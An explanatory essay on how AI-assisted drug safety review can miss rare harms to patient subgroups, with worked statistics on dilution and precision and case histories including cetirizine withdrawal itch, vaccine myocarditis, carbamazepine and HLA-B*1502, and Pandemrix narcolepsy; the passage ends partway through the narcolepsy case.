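# Can AI-assisted review detect rare harms to patient subgroups that averages hide?

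## Drug safety review and the places where AI now does part of it

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harms, mostly after they reach the market. *Sources of Safety Data and Statistical Strategies for Design and Analysis* (Izem, Sanchez-Kam and colleagues, 2018) explains that companies design pre-approval trials mainly to show that a drug works. These trials enrol too few patients, for too short a time, to find rare harms, and they often exclude pregnant women, children, the elderly and people with other severe illnesses. A harm that affects one user in several thousand, or only the kinds of patients the trials excluded, will usually be discovered after approval, if at all.

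An adverse event is any unwanted medical occurrence after a treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. An adverse drug reaction is an adverse event that someone at least reasonably suspects the drug caused. Much of drug safety review is working out which events are reactions. Computers have done part of that work since the late 1990s, and language models have recently taken on more of it. Whether these tools catch a harm confined to a few patients depends partly on which steps of the review they are used for.

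### From one patient's itch to a warning label

Cetirizine, sold as Zyrtec and under other names, is a common allergy tablet. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in December 1995, and Americans have been able to buy it without a prescription since November 2007. Some people who stop taking it after months or years of daily use develop severe itching within a few days. The itching can cover much of the body and keep them from working or sleeping.

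Such a harm enters the system as a spontaneous report, an account that a patient, clinician or company sends to a safety database. A valid report needs only an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspect product and an adverse reaction (Ball and Dal Pan, 2022, *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance*). In the United States, reporting is voluntary for patients and clinicians, but manufacturers must report the adverse reactions they learn about.

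Few people chose to report itching after they stopped taking cetirizine or its close relative levocetirizine. *Unbearable Pruritus After Withdrawal of (Levo)cetirizine* (Ekhart, van der Horst and van Hunsel, 2016) describes all twelve reports that the Dutch monitoring centre, Lareb, had received since 1989. Eight came from consumers. None scored higher than "possible" on the Naranjo scale, a standard method for assessing causality.

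Staff or software then code each report, translating the reporter's words into terms from a standard dictionary, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), so that a computer can count similar reports together. The dictionary does not always have a term that fits the complaint. For *Pruritus after discontinuation of cetirizine*, Chung, La Grenade and Harinstein (2019) searched for cases at the FDA under eight terms, including "Pruritus" (itching), "Urticaria" (hives), "Drug withdrawal syndrome" and "Rebound effect". None of the eight means "itching that begins when the drug stops", so reports of the same harm could be scattered under several terms.

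The coded report goes into a database. The FDA used the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) for years, then moved its data to a new Adverse Event Monitoring System in March 2026. The European Union's database, EudraVigilance, held 31.2 million reports on 17.9 million cases at the end of 2025, according to the *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) from the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The World Health Organization's VigiBase held more than 40 million reports at the end of 2024, according to its *VigiBase* resource profile. The three overlap heavily, since one report can end up in all of them. None of them records how many people took a drug without trouble, so nobody can use them to calculate how often a harm occurs.

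Analysts work around this gap with disproportionality analysis, which compares how often an event appears in reports on one drug with how often it appears in reports on the other drugs in the database. *High‐risks drug adverse events associated with Cetirizine and Loratadine*, a retrospective study of FDA data, found 828 reports of "withdrawal syndrome" for cetirizine and a reporting odds ratio of 15.53. This means the odds that a report named this event were roughly fifteen times as high for cetirizine as for the comparison drugs. The event code doesn't describe the patients' symptoms, and attention may have inflated the count. Chung and colleagues found that reporting rose from 2008, just after cetirizine became available over the counter and as sufferers began to find one another online, where some websites urged them to write to the FDA.

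A high ratio is at most a signal, meaning information that suggests a new or changed link between a drug and a harm that deserves investigation. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) convenes regulators, companies and academics to write guidance. Its *Practical Aspects of Signal Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (2010) states that such statistics help people find signals but provide no evidence of causation. Somebody has to read the cases to assess whether the drug caused the harm.

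The obvious alternative explanation for the itching was that cetirizine had been suppressing an itch the patient already had. Chung and colleagues therefore excluded every report that mentioned an earlier skin condition, an unknown reason for taking the drug or another likely cause. They also removed duplicates and, among the FDA reports, those without a serious outcome. That left 146 cases. The median patient had taken cetirizine for two years and began to itch two days after stopping. The best evidence came from 55 people who restarted the tablets and then stopped again. The itch came back in 54 of them, too many to be a coincidence, and the remaining report did not give the outcome.

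The FDA had meanwhile put the itch on its *July - September 2017* list of potential signals, and in April 2018 the prescription label for levocetirizine began listing it among the adverse reactions. By July 2023 the agency had found 209 further cases, 87% of them reported by users. In May 2025, more than 29 years after cetirizine came on the market, the FDA (2025) took the stronger step of announcing a formal warning for the prescription versions, and said it would ask manufacturers to add one to over-the-counter packets.

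Most suspected harms are screened out before the EU's expert safety committee assesses them, so it matters a great deal who or what does the screening. In 2025, EudraVigilance received about 1.77 million reports on marketed medicines, and EMA staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail. The committee assessed 60 confirmed signals, some from EMA and some from national agencies. Of these, 26 led to a recommendation to change the product information, and 21 were still under assessment at the end of the year.

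### How trial review differs

Reviewers of a clinical trial know how many people took the drug and usually have a control group who did not. They can therefore compare the rate of an event in each group, whereas reviewers of spontaneous reports have only a ratio of ratios, which publicity can inflate. But trial reviewers have too few patients. If a trial includes forty people over 75 and two of them have a serious bleed, the reviewer can calculate the exact rate but has almost no idea whether the drug was responsible.

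Trial length also limits what a review can detect. In the FDA's later series of cetirizine reports, half of the users whose reports gave a duration had taken the drug for 33 months or more before they stopped and developed itching. A trial that lasts a few weeks and stops counting events when treatment ends would have been unlikely to record the problem, however carefully anyone reviewed the data.

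### Three kinds of AI reviewer

"AI reviewer" here means any algorithm or model that reads, ranks, filters, summarises or judges safety evidence, alone or for a human. This broad definition matches the field's usage. CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) counts even the simple statistics of the late 1990s as an early form of AI.

Those counting statistics are the oldest kind. They take coded reports and list the drug-event pairs that turn up more often than expected, which specialists then review. They don't use the free text in which a patient describes what happened. Several also pull the ratio towards "nothing unusual" when a pair has few reports. This prevents many false alarms, but it also makes a harm with few reports harder to notice.

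Trained classifiers and rankers learn from examples that people have labelled. Agencies use such software to find duplicate reports in all three big databases, and others use it to assign codes or to decide which reports a person should read first. Ball and Dal Pan, both of the FDA, describe an experimental classifier that separated reports with enough detail for a causality judgement from those without. According to CIOMS, some ranking models take account of causality scores and of the share of reports that come from health professionals. These features are sensible in general but poorly suited to cetirizine, because the Dutch reports all had low causality scores and only 14 of the 146 cases in the American series came from a physician or nurse practitioner. A model that had learned to favour clinicians' reports would probably have ranked reports of this harm lower.

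Language models, the newest kind, work on the text itself. They extract drugs and events from hospital notes, screen the scientific literature, summarise case files and, in some experiments, judge whether the drug caused the event. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Kim, Oh and Jeong, 2026) reviewed 83 studies published up to March 2026. The models were better at finding mentions of a reaction than at attributing it to a cause. In the studies of drug interactions and signal evaluation, they often caught most of the true problems but also raised many false alarms. Most of the 83 were retrospective, benchmark or proof-of-concept studies, so they provide little evidence about what happens when an agency relies on such a model, and many of the models tested are now several generations old. Agencies have started using language models without waiting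 for better evidence. FDA staff, for instance, already have a general-purpose assistant called Elsa.

Causality assessment is hard to automate. Ball and Dal Pan point out that assessors still rely mainly on expert judgement, weighing timing, alternative causes and medical plausibility all at once, and that nobody has described this process in enough detail to program it. A language model can produce an answer without such a description, but the answer is hard to check because the experts who supply the reference answers may disagree.

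The consequences of an AI reviewer's mistakes also depend on where it is used in the process. If a model wrongly flags a report, a person spends a few minutes reading it, but a report wrongly set aside at the start may never be read, leaving the error undiscovered.

### Scoring a reviewer

The usual measures all come from one two-by-two table. In an invented example, a reviewer goes through 10,000 reports, of which 100 describe a true case of a serious reaction.

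| | True case | Not a true case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

- **Prevalence** is the share of all cases examined that are true cases: 100 of 10,000, or 1%.
- **Sensitivity**, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of true cases that the reviewer finds: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- **Specificity** is the share of the other cases that it correctly leaves alone: 9,405 of 9,900, or 95%.
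- **Precision**, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are true: 80 of 575, or about 14%.

The reviewer's precision is surprisingly low. It is right about 95% of the harmless reports, yet six out of seven of its alarms are false because there are so many harmless reports. If the reaction were ten times rarer, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, precision would fall below 2%. A precision figure therefore means little without the prevalence of the reaction in the reports tested. Many studies also quote an F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision into one number (here about 0.24) and does not count the harmless reports that the reviewer correctly left alone.

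Filling in the table requires knowing which column each report belongs in. Either a panel of experts decides, or the testers use a reference set, which is a list of drug-event pairs that they treat as true or false links. Mistakes in the panel's decisions or the reference set make the scores less accurate.

### Two averages

An average can hide a harmed group of patients in two separate ways, and the sections that follow examine both.

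The average harm over all the patients who take a drug can hide a greater risk to some of them. The manufacturer of cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug, withdrew it in 2001. Izem and colleagues cite 385 nonfatal cases of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that can destroy the kidneys, among an estimated 700,000 American users, or about one reported case for every 1,800 users. But the risk was higher for people on the full dose and for people who also took gemfibrozil, another drug for blood fats, so the overall figure was too low for them and too high for everybody else. Risk can also differ by age. In 2025, the EU's safety committee took up a signal about elderly people who needed hospital care after a chikungunya vaccine.

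The other is the AI reviewer's average score over all the cases in a test. Overall accuracy, the share of all reports that a reviewer sorts correctly, is the most misleading of these scores. The reviewer in the table scores just under 95%, while a program that flagged nothing would score 99% and miss every true case. Sensitivity is a better measure, but it is also an average. Suppose that 10 of the 100 true cases concern patients over 75, and that the reviewer finds 1 of those 10 and 79 of the 90 cases in younger patients. Its overall sensitivity is still 80%, but its sensitivity for the older patients is only 10%, which nobody will know unless the testers calculate it separately. CIOMS recommends doing so "when possible"; the qualification is necessary because a test set may contain only two or three such cases, or none.

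Fixing one of these problems does not fix the other. A model could read every report perfectly, but harm to a small group would still be hidden if the next step calculated a single risk for all patients. An agency could also calculate risks separately for every age group and still miss the harm because a classifier had already discarded the unusual reports. Both problems are likely to affect the same patients, since a harm confined to a small group adds little to the drug's overall figures and supplies few examples for training or testing a reviewer.

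## The arithmetic by which an average hides a rare harm

### Dilution

Suppose a million people take a drug, and 1 in 10,000 of them would have developed liver failure over the same period without it. That makes 100 expected cases. Suppose the drug also adds a risk of 1 in 1,000 for 2% of its users, perhaps because of a gene or a second medicine, and none for anyone else. Those 20,000 people would have 20 extra cases, bringing the total to 120.

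| Group examined | Users | Cases expected without the drug | Actual cases | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000,000 | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| A tenth of users, including the whole subgroup | 100,000 | 10 | 30 | 3 |
| The subgroup alone | 20,000 | 2 | 22 | 11 |
| Everybody outside the subgroup | 980,000 | 98 | 98 | 1 |

When the background risk is the same for everybody, the overall ratio equals 1 + (the subgroup's share of users) × (the subgroup's ratio − 1), which here is 1 + 0.02 × 10, or 1.2. If the subgroup were half the size, the overall ratio would be 1.1. The second row of the table shows a partial success, in which an analyst who doesn't know the true risk factor looks at a broader group that happens to contain everybody at risk and gets a ratio of 3.

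An excess of 20 cases over an expected 100 is detectable, since chance alone would produce 120 or more cases only about 3% of the time. But that calculation assumes the background risk is exactly right, when in practice it is an estimate, usually from other patients in other years. If the true background were 1.2 in 10,000, the drug would look harmless overall. In the subgroup, the same error would raise the expected number only from 2 to 2.4, and 22 cases would still be far too many. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, point out that unmeasured differences between patients are an especially plausible explanation when an effect is small. Dilution makes a large subgroup effect look small overall, so reviewers can reasonably attribute it to something else.

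Epidemiologists call it effect modification when a drug's effect differs with some characteristic of the patient. Hammad and colleagues advise analysts to report the result for each level of the characteristic, not merely adjust for it. A stratified analysis adjusts for a characteristic such as age but still produces a single overall estimate. In the example, adjusting the count for subgroup membership would give 1.2 again.

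### What a trial with no cases rules out

Before approval, the numbers are much smaller. If 3,000 people take the same drug in a trial, about 60 of them belong to the subgroup. Those 60 can expect 60 × 0.001 = 0.06 extra cases, and the chance of even one is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰, or about 6%. A reviewer could not do much with that one case either, because the 3,000 can also expect 0.3 background cases, so a single case of liver failure on the drug is five times as likely to be a coincidence as a reaction. In about 70% of such trials, nobody on the drug would have liver failure.

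It is tempting to read zero cases as zero risk. A standard calculation, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (2004) sets out in its exact form, shows how much risk remains possible. If each patient independently has a risk p, the chance that n patients all escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

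Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small risks, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. After zero events in n patients, the true risk could still be as high as about 3 in n. The approximation is good when n is above about 30.

For the whole trial, the upper limit on the risk is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the background risk. For the 60 people in the subgroup, it is 3/60, or 1 in 20. Their actual risk is 1.1 in 1,000, so seeing no cases among them is compatible with a risk about 45 times the real one. The whole-trial limit applies to the average risk across all 3,000 people, but a reader who sees only that limit may conclude that nobody in the trial faced a risk above 1 in 1,000.

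By the same rule, a trial needs about 3,000 people from the subgroup to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one extra case. If the subgroup makes up 2% of the patients, the trial needs 150,000 people on the drug.

Investigators also use the rule of three to work out what a study of a feasible size could show. For *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* (2023), a study of an inhaled painkiller, they judged they could recruit 1,250 patients within two years. If none of those patients had a liver event, the risk would be below 2.4 per 1,000 with 95% confidence. But the investigators expected about 16 liver events even if the drug caused none, so they added a control group of similar size. The rule no longer helps once background cases appear, because the reviewer then has to compare two rates, which takes many more patients.

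The reliability of a count of zero harms depends on how well the trial looked for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (2007) recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked for harms and how long they followed the patients. If a trial stopped looking too early to record the cetirizine itch, its count of zero would put no limit on that risk.

### Looking in every group

Calculating the risk separately for each age group, each sex, each common second medicine and so on can reveal a harm that the average hides, but chance produces differences between groups too. At the usual 5% threshold, a test on a group in which the drug does nothing still gives a false alarm one time in twenty. With k independent tests of this kind, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 14% for three tests, 64% for twenty and over 99% for a hundred. The investigators of ISIS-2,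 a large trial of heart attack treatments, illustrated the danger by analysing their patients by star sign. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* (2018) cites their analysis as an example for other researchers.

The tests that raise these false alarms also usually miss true differences. *Cumulative subgroup analysis to reduce waste in clinical research for individualised medicine* (2016) simulated trials in which one patient characteristic changed the effect of treatment and three others did not. When the true difference was mild, the test detected it in 6.2% of trials, while it flagged each irrelevant characteristic in about 5%. It flagged at least one of the three irrelevant characteristics in 14% of trials, so a false finding was more than twice as common as the true one. With the largest difference simulated, detection rose to 17.9%. Tripling the trial from 200 to 600 patients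 per arm raised detection only from 7.5% to 12.6%. In the simulations that varied how common the outcome was, it affected 20% to 40% of control patients, whereas a harm that affects one in 10,000 would give such a test almost no cases to count.

Part of the weakness comes from the test that subgroup comparisons require. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance on how to report randomised trials, states that the important question is whether effects differ between subgroups, not whether the effect within one subgroup is significant. Answering it takes an interaction test, which compares two uncertain estimates and therefore typically has low power, meaning a low chance of detecting a difference that exists. In one survey that the guidance cites, 35 of 50 trial reports contained subgroup analyses, and only 42% of those used an interaction test.

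The simplest correction for multiple testing, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For twenty groups the threshold becomes 0.25%, and the chance of at least one false alarm returns to about 5%. The correction also reduces the test's power to detect real differences. A test with an 80% chance of detecting a particular difference at the 5% threshold has a 41% chance at 0.25%, and a 25% chance if the analyst corrects for a hundred groups. To get back to 80% with twenty groups, the study needs about 1.9 times as many patients.

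How much this matters depends on the counts. With complete records on all million users, the subgroup has 22 cases against 2 expected. The probability of at least that many cases by chance is less than one in a trillion, so the result would remain significant after any plausible correction. If doctors report only a tenth of cases, the subgroup has about 2 reports against 0.2 expected. The ratio is about as high as before, but chance alone would produce two or more reports 1.8% of the time. An analyst who tested only this group would flag the result, while one who tested twenty groups and corrected for it would dismiss the result as noise, even though both followed good practice.

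Researchers disagree about whether to risk more false alarms or more missed differences. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* (2025) reports a trend towards a 10% threshold for interaction tests, on the grounds that missing a real difference may be worse than a false alarm. At that threshold, twenty independent tests give at least one false alarm 88% of the time. For safety work, the looser threshold seems defensible if a false alarm only leads somebody to read the cases, but much less so if it leads to a warning that frightens patients off a useful drug.

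The other common defence is to test fewer groups. *Challenges and Solutions to Pre- and Post-Randomization Subgroup Analyses* (2014) recommends keeping to analyses that the investigators specified in advance and that make biological sense. This reduces false alarms, but it also excludes any group that nobody thought of before the data came in.

### The reviewer's average

Dilution affects an AI reviewer's own scores in a similar way. Suppose a database receives 100,000 reports, of which 100 are true cases of a reaction, and the reviewer has 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity. It would flag 80 of the true cases and 1% of the other 99,900 reports, which is 999 false alarms, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct. On a test set of 100 true cases and 100 others, the same reviewer would be expected to flag 80 true cases and raise one false alarm, so about 99% of its flags would be correct.

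| | Real mix: 100 true cases in 100,000 | Balanced test: 100 true cases in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged | 80 | 80 |
| False alarms | 999 | 1 |
| Precision | 7% | 99% |
| Accuracy | 99% | 89.5% |
| Accuracy of a program that flags nothing | 99.9% | 50% |

Nothing about the reviewer has changed between the columns. Bulgakov and Turchin (2026), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, give the general formula, in which p is now the prevalence:

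precision = (p × sensitivity) ÷ [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

A flag multiplies the odds that a report is a true case by sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), which for this reviewer is 80. The odds rise from 1:1 to 80:1 in the balanced test, and from 1:999 to about 1:12 in the database.

Raising the sensitivity to 100% would lift precision in the database only from 7% to 9%. Specificity has far more influence. For half of its alarms to be correct, the reviewer would need a specificity of about 99.92%. If specificity fell from 99% to 98%, the false alarms would double to 1,998 and precision would fall below 4%, but accuracy would drop by just one percentage point. If the reviewer missed all 100 true cases, its accuracy would fall by less than a tenth of a point.

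In some safety tasks, the cases being sought are much rarer than 1 in 1,000. CIOMS gives the example of a database of one million reports in which 10% have a duplicate. The chance that a randomly chosen pair is a duplicate is 1 in 10 million. A program that compared every possible pair with 99% specificity would produce about five billion false matches for 50,000 real ones.

*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) shows the fall in precision on real data. It reports a competition in which eleven teams built software to find early cancer in images of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that occasionally becomes cancerous. The organisers measured precision at the setting where each system found 90% of the cancers. On the full hidden test set, where 3,232 of about 26,400 images showed early cancer,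 the best system reached 32%. When the images were resampled to a more realistic one cancer per hundred normal images, its precision was 3.5%, and every other system's was lower. The odds calculation, applied to the 32%, predicts a little over 3%, so the change in prevalence accounts for nearly all of the fall.

The same system had an AUROC of 0.92. This widely quoted score is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen non-case. It does not depend on prevalence, so it did not reveal the problem. Accuracy was no more informative. One team reported 97% accuracy on its own validation images, but a program that flagged nothing would have scored about 95% on them.

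Researchers have good reason to add true cases to a test set, since a random sample of reports may contain hardly any. If they know the real prevalence, they can correct the precision with the formula. Sensitivity is harder to correct. CIOMS warns that testers who find the extra cases with a shortcut, such as a keyword search, tend to collect the easy ones, which makes the reviewer's sensitivity look higher than it is. *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition* (Norén, Meldau and Ellenius, 2025) also lists a lack of difficult true cases among the pitfalls of testing on rare events.

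Reports from a harmed subgroup may well be among the difficult ones. In the example of the drug with 120 cases of liver failure, an AI reviewer might screen the reports before anyone counts them. Suppose it finds nine in ten of the cases outside the subgroup but only one in ten of those inside, because their symptoms are unusual. Its overall sensitivity would be 75%, but it would pass on only about 2 of the subgroup's 22 cases. An analyst would expect 2 cases without the drug, so even a correct separate calculation for the subgroup would not reveal the harm.

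### Limits for any reviewer

Several of these limits don't depend on the reviewer's skill. If a trial contains 60 people at risk and none of them has the event, neither an expert committee nor a language model can get the upper limit on the risk much below 1 in 20 from that trial alone. Better reading helps only when the records contain evidence that the counts leave out. A single detailed report can contain such evidence, as when the cetirizine patients restarted the tablets, stopped again and itched again.

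Even an infinitely large randomised trial generally cannot determine how many people a treatment harms, meaning how many have a bad outcome with it but would have had a good one without it (Kallus, 2022, *What's the Harm?*). This is because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment. If half of the patients recover with a drug and half recover without it, the drug may have no effect on anyone, or it may cure half of the patients and harm the other half.

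The data do give a range for the number of people harmed. If a huge trial measured both risks exactly, and found 100 cases per million users without the drug and 120 with it, then by Kallus's formulas the drug harmed at least 20 of the million users and possibly as many as 120. The higher figure would be right if the drug prevented all 100 background cases and caused 120 new ones. That extreme is biologically absurd for most drugs, but the counts are consistent with it, so ruling it out takes knowledge of biology.

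Grouping patients by known characteristics can narrow the range. Suppose that the drug also prevents 20 cases outside the subgroup. The total is then 100 with or without the drug, so the average effect is zero. From the totals alone, the number harmed could be anything from 0 to 100 per million. Analyzing the subgroup separately, with 22 cases on the drug and 2 without it, raises the minimum to 20. This works only if somebody has recorded the characteristic that defines the subgroup. If that characteristic is a gene that nobody tested for, the minimum stays at zero.

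The 2% subgroup and the elevenfold risk are invented, as are the reviewer's 80% and 99%. If most real harms fall on a subgroup that makes up a fifth of users, or raise the risk of an extremely rare event a thousandfold, dilution is a much smaller problem than the example suggests. The formulas hold for any values, but only the histories of actual drugs can show which values are typical.

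## Case histories of harms confined to a few patients

The hypothetical liver drug gave 2% of its users eleven times the usual risk. Real harms have been even more concentrated in particular groups. In the three cases below, those groups were teenage boys and young men, carriers of one gene variant, and children. Routine statistical screening did not detect any of these harms first.

### Heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccines

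Israel was the first to notice cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in people who had received the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. By late February 2021, its health ministry had about 40 reports in recipients aged 16 to 30, and it asked the American agencies whether they had seen the same thing. Their draft reply, *Summary of VAERS Reports of myocarditis, pericarditis and myopericarditis following vaccination*, describes a search of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), the US database of spontaneous reports about vaccines. The search found 27 cases of myocarditis or pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart), a rate of 0.7 per million doses.

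That rate covered all ages. The ministry had also asked how many doses Americans aged 16 to 30 had received, and the draft left the answer for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to fill in. Without it, nobody could calculate a rate for the age group that worried the Israelis. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Supporting Documents Failure to Warn Part 02* (2025) includes a 1 March email in which a CDC employee told colleagues that "we aren't seeing an increase in myocarditis". This was probably an honest reading of the figures, because most American states were still giving priority to older people and health workers, while Israel had already opened vaccination to everyone over 16.

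By 17 May, an expert group that reviewed the American data every week had found that the cases occurred mostly in adolescents and young adults, more often in males, more often after the second dose, and typically within four days (CDC, *COVID-19 VaST Work Group Report*, 2021). Yet the same report states that rates had not differed from the expected baseline. A week later, CDC's next *COVID-19 VaST Work Group Report* described an excess in VAERS among people aged 16 to 24 after the second dose, but a second monitoring system, the Vaccine Safety Datalink, still showed none.

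The Datalink should have worked better than a system of voluntary reports, because it uses the health records of eight American health plans and also counts the people who had no trouble. *Surveillance for Adverse Events After COVID-19 mRNA Vaccination* (Klein and colleagues, 2021) describes how it monitored 23 serious outcomes. Every week, software compared people who had received a dose in the previous 1 to 21 days with similar people whose latest dose was 22 to 42 days old. A signal required a one-sided p-value below 0.0048, to keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% over two years of weekly checks.

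By 26 June 2021, the system had covered 11.8 million doses in 6.2 million people, and no outcome had met the threshold. The ratio for myocarditis and pericarditis together was about 1.2, which is compatible with no effect. But among people aged 12 to 39, the rate in the first week after a dose was nearly ten times the rate in the comparison period, which amounted to about six extra cases per million doses.

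The main analysis adjusted for age and sex but still gave one ratio for everybody, and the average vaccinated person was 49. The investigators added the analysis of younger people only after concerns had arisen during the surveillance, so the tenfold ratio it found confirmed a harm that others had already noticed. The FDA added a warning about heart inflammation to the vaccines' information sheets in late June, while the preset analysis still showed no signal.

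The three-week window, as well as age, diluted the measured risk. If a risk is ten times the normal level for one week and then returns to normal, the ratio over three weeks is only 4. A shorter window would have made the screen more sensitive to this harm but less sensitive to one that took two weeks to develop, and the designers had to choose the window before they knew how soon a harm would appear. *Myocarditis or Pericarditis Following mRNA COVID-19 Vaccination* cites a later Datalink analysis of people aged 18 to 39, which found the highest risk in the week after the second dose.

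Military doctors found clearer evidence in a much smaller group. The news site Rappler reported that they found 19 cases after the second dose among 436,000 male service members, when general population rates predicted eight or fewer. Most service members are young, so the group included many people at risk and few of the older people who diluted the other figures.

*Myocarditis Cases Reported After mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccination in the US* (Oster, Shay and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest American breakdown. CDC staff checked the reports against a case definition, and 1,626 met it. The rates below are per million doses, for the week after a second Pfizer-BioNTech dose. The expected rates come from insurance claims for 2017 to 2019.

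| Group | Reported | Expected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Males 12–15 | 70.7 | 0.53 | 133 |
| Males 16–17 | 105.9 | 1.34 | 79 |
| Males 18–24 | 52.4 | 1.76 | 30 |
| Males 30–39 | 7.1 | 0.63 | 11 |
| Males 50–64 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.9 |
| Females 16–17 | 11.0 | 0.42 | 26 |
| Females 50–64 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.5 |

Reports averaged about 3.8 per million doses across both vaccines, all ages and all doses, so the figure for boys of 16 and 17 was about 28 times the average. The ratio for older women was 0.5, probably because doctors failed to report many ordinary cases rather than because the vaccine protected them. If so, the true rates for the young may be higher than the table shows.

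*Myocarditis after BNT162b2 mRNA Vaccine against Covid-19 in Israel* (2021) found 5.3 times the expected number of cases overall, and 13.6 times the expected number among males aged 16 to 19 after the second dose. By then, the overall ratio understated the risk to young males but was high enough that the harm was hard to overlook. The average was most misleading earlier, when few young people had received the vaccine and a warning would have been most useful.

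The Israeli investigators judged 95% of the cases mild, but later follow-up elsewhere showed that symptoms can persist. Deng, Van Eldik and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance and follow up outcomes of myocarditis after mRNA COVID-19 vaccination*, followed 256 Australian patients. Of those who answered at 12 to 18 months, 35% still had symptoms. The share was 29% among men but 51% among women, whose higher rate is hidden in the overall figure because they made up only a quarter of the cases. These percentages are probably too high for patients in general, because participants had been more likely than non-participants to leave hospital with symptoms.

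### Carbamazepine and one gene variant

Carbamazepine treats epilepsy, bipolar disorder and trigeminal neuralgia, a severe facial pain. It occasionally causes Stevens-Johnson syndrome or the more extensive toxic epidermal necrolysis, both of which make the skin blister and come away. Galloway, Dello Russo and colleagues (2026), in *HLA genotype testing for carbamazepine, oxcarbazepine and eslicarbazepine*, put the death rate at up to 5% for Stevens-Johnson syndrome and over 30% for toxic epidermal necrolysis.

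Doctors had known about the reaction for decades, but the overall figures hid which patients were most at risk. Galloway and colleagues cite a risk of about 1 in 20,000 for European patients and 1 in 400 for Han Chinese patients. Applying the European figure to Han Chinese patients in Taiwan would have understated their risk by a factor of fifty.

Doctors in Taiwan saw the reaction often enough to study it. In 2004, Wen-Hung Chung, Shuen-Iu Hung and their colleagues reported in *Nature* that all 44 of their patients with the reaction carried HLA-B\*1502, a variant of an immune system gene, compared with only 3 of 101 patients who had taken carbamazepine without trouble. A comparison of 145 people was enough to reveal the link because the investigators had measured the right characteristic.

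A search of coded safety reports probably could not have done the same, because reports usually give the patient's age and sex but very rarely a gene test result. A search by country might have revealed the excess in Taiwan without explaining it. A language model that read every narrative would have had the same difficulty, since nobody had written down the relevant fact.

In *Carbamazepine-induced toxic effects and HLA-B\*1502 screening in Taiwan*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2011) then tested whether the finding could prevent harm. At 23 hospitals, they recruited 4,877 people who had never taken carbamazepine and tested them for the variant. They told the 7.7% who carried it to avoid the drug and advised the others to take it. Interviewers telephoned every participant weekly for two months. Mild, temporary rashes developed in 4.3%, but none of the non-carriers who took carbamazepine developed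 either severe reaction. At the earlier Taiwanese rate of 0.23%, about ten of them would have.

The study had no randomised control group, and the comparison rate came from 2002 to 2004. Doctors might have become more careful since then, though that alone is unlikely to have reduced ten cases to none. Galloway and colleagues put the number who took the drug at 4,120, so by the rule of three, the true risk for non-carriers could still be as high as about 1 in 1,400.

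If nearly all the severe reactions occur in the 7.7% who carry the variant, an overall risk of 0.23% implies a risk of about 3% for carriers. Around 97 in 100 carriers would therefore take the drug without this reaction, and a doctor with only a few such patients could easily conclude that the drug was safe.

The finding applied to only some patients in Europe. *A marker for Stevens-Johnson syndrome* (2006) describes twelve French and German patients with the reaction. Only four carried HLA-B\*1502, and all four had Asian ancestry. Researchers later linked a different variant, HLA-A\*31:01, to carbamazepine reactions in Europeans and Japanese, so a reviewer who knew only about the first variant would have wrongly reassured some patients.

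Galloway and colleagues now recommend testing every new patient for three variants, whatever their ancestry, partly because people do not always know or disclose it. They cite an estimate that doctors must test 461 Asian patients for HLA-B\*1502 to prevent one severe skin reaction. Preventing one severe reaction by testing northern Europeans for HLA-A\*31:01 takes 3,667 tests.

### Narcolepsy after Pandemrix

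About 30 million Europeans received Pandemrix, a vaccine against the 2009 swine flu virus. During 2010, Markku Partinen, a sleep specialist in Helsinki, and other Finnish doctors began to see unusually many children with narcolepsy, a lifelong disorder that causes sudden daytime sleep attacks. Swedish doctors also reported cases. In August, the Swedish regulator announced an investigation and Finland suspended use of the vaccine.

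At first, the doctors had a sense of how many such children they normally saw, which was informative because the disease is so rare in childhood. Partinen and colleagues (2012) later counted the diagnoses. From 2002 to 2009, the yearly rate among Finns under 17 averaged 0.31 per 100,000. In 2010 it was 5.3, a seventeenfold increase that came from just 54 children, 50 of whom had received Pandemrix. The rate did not rise among adults over 20. These numbers imply that the national rate for all ages roughly doubled, which an analyst could have attributed to better diagnosis.

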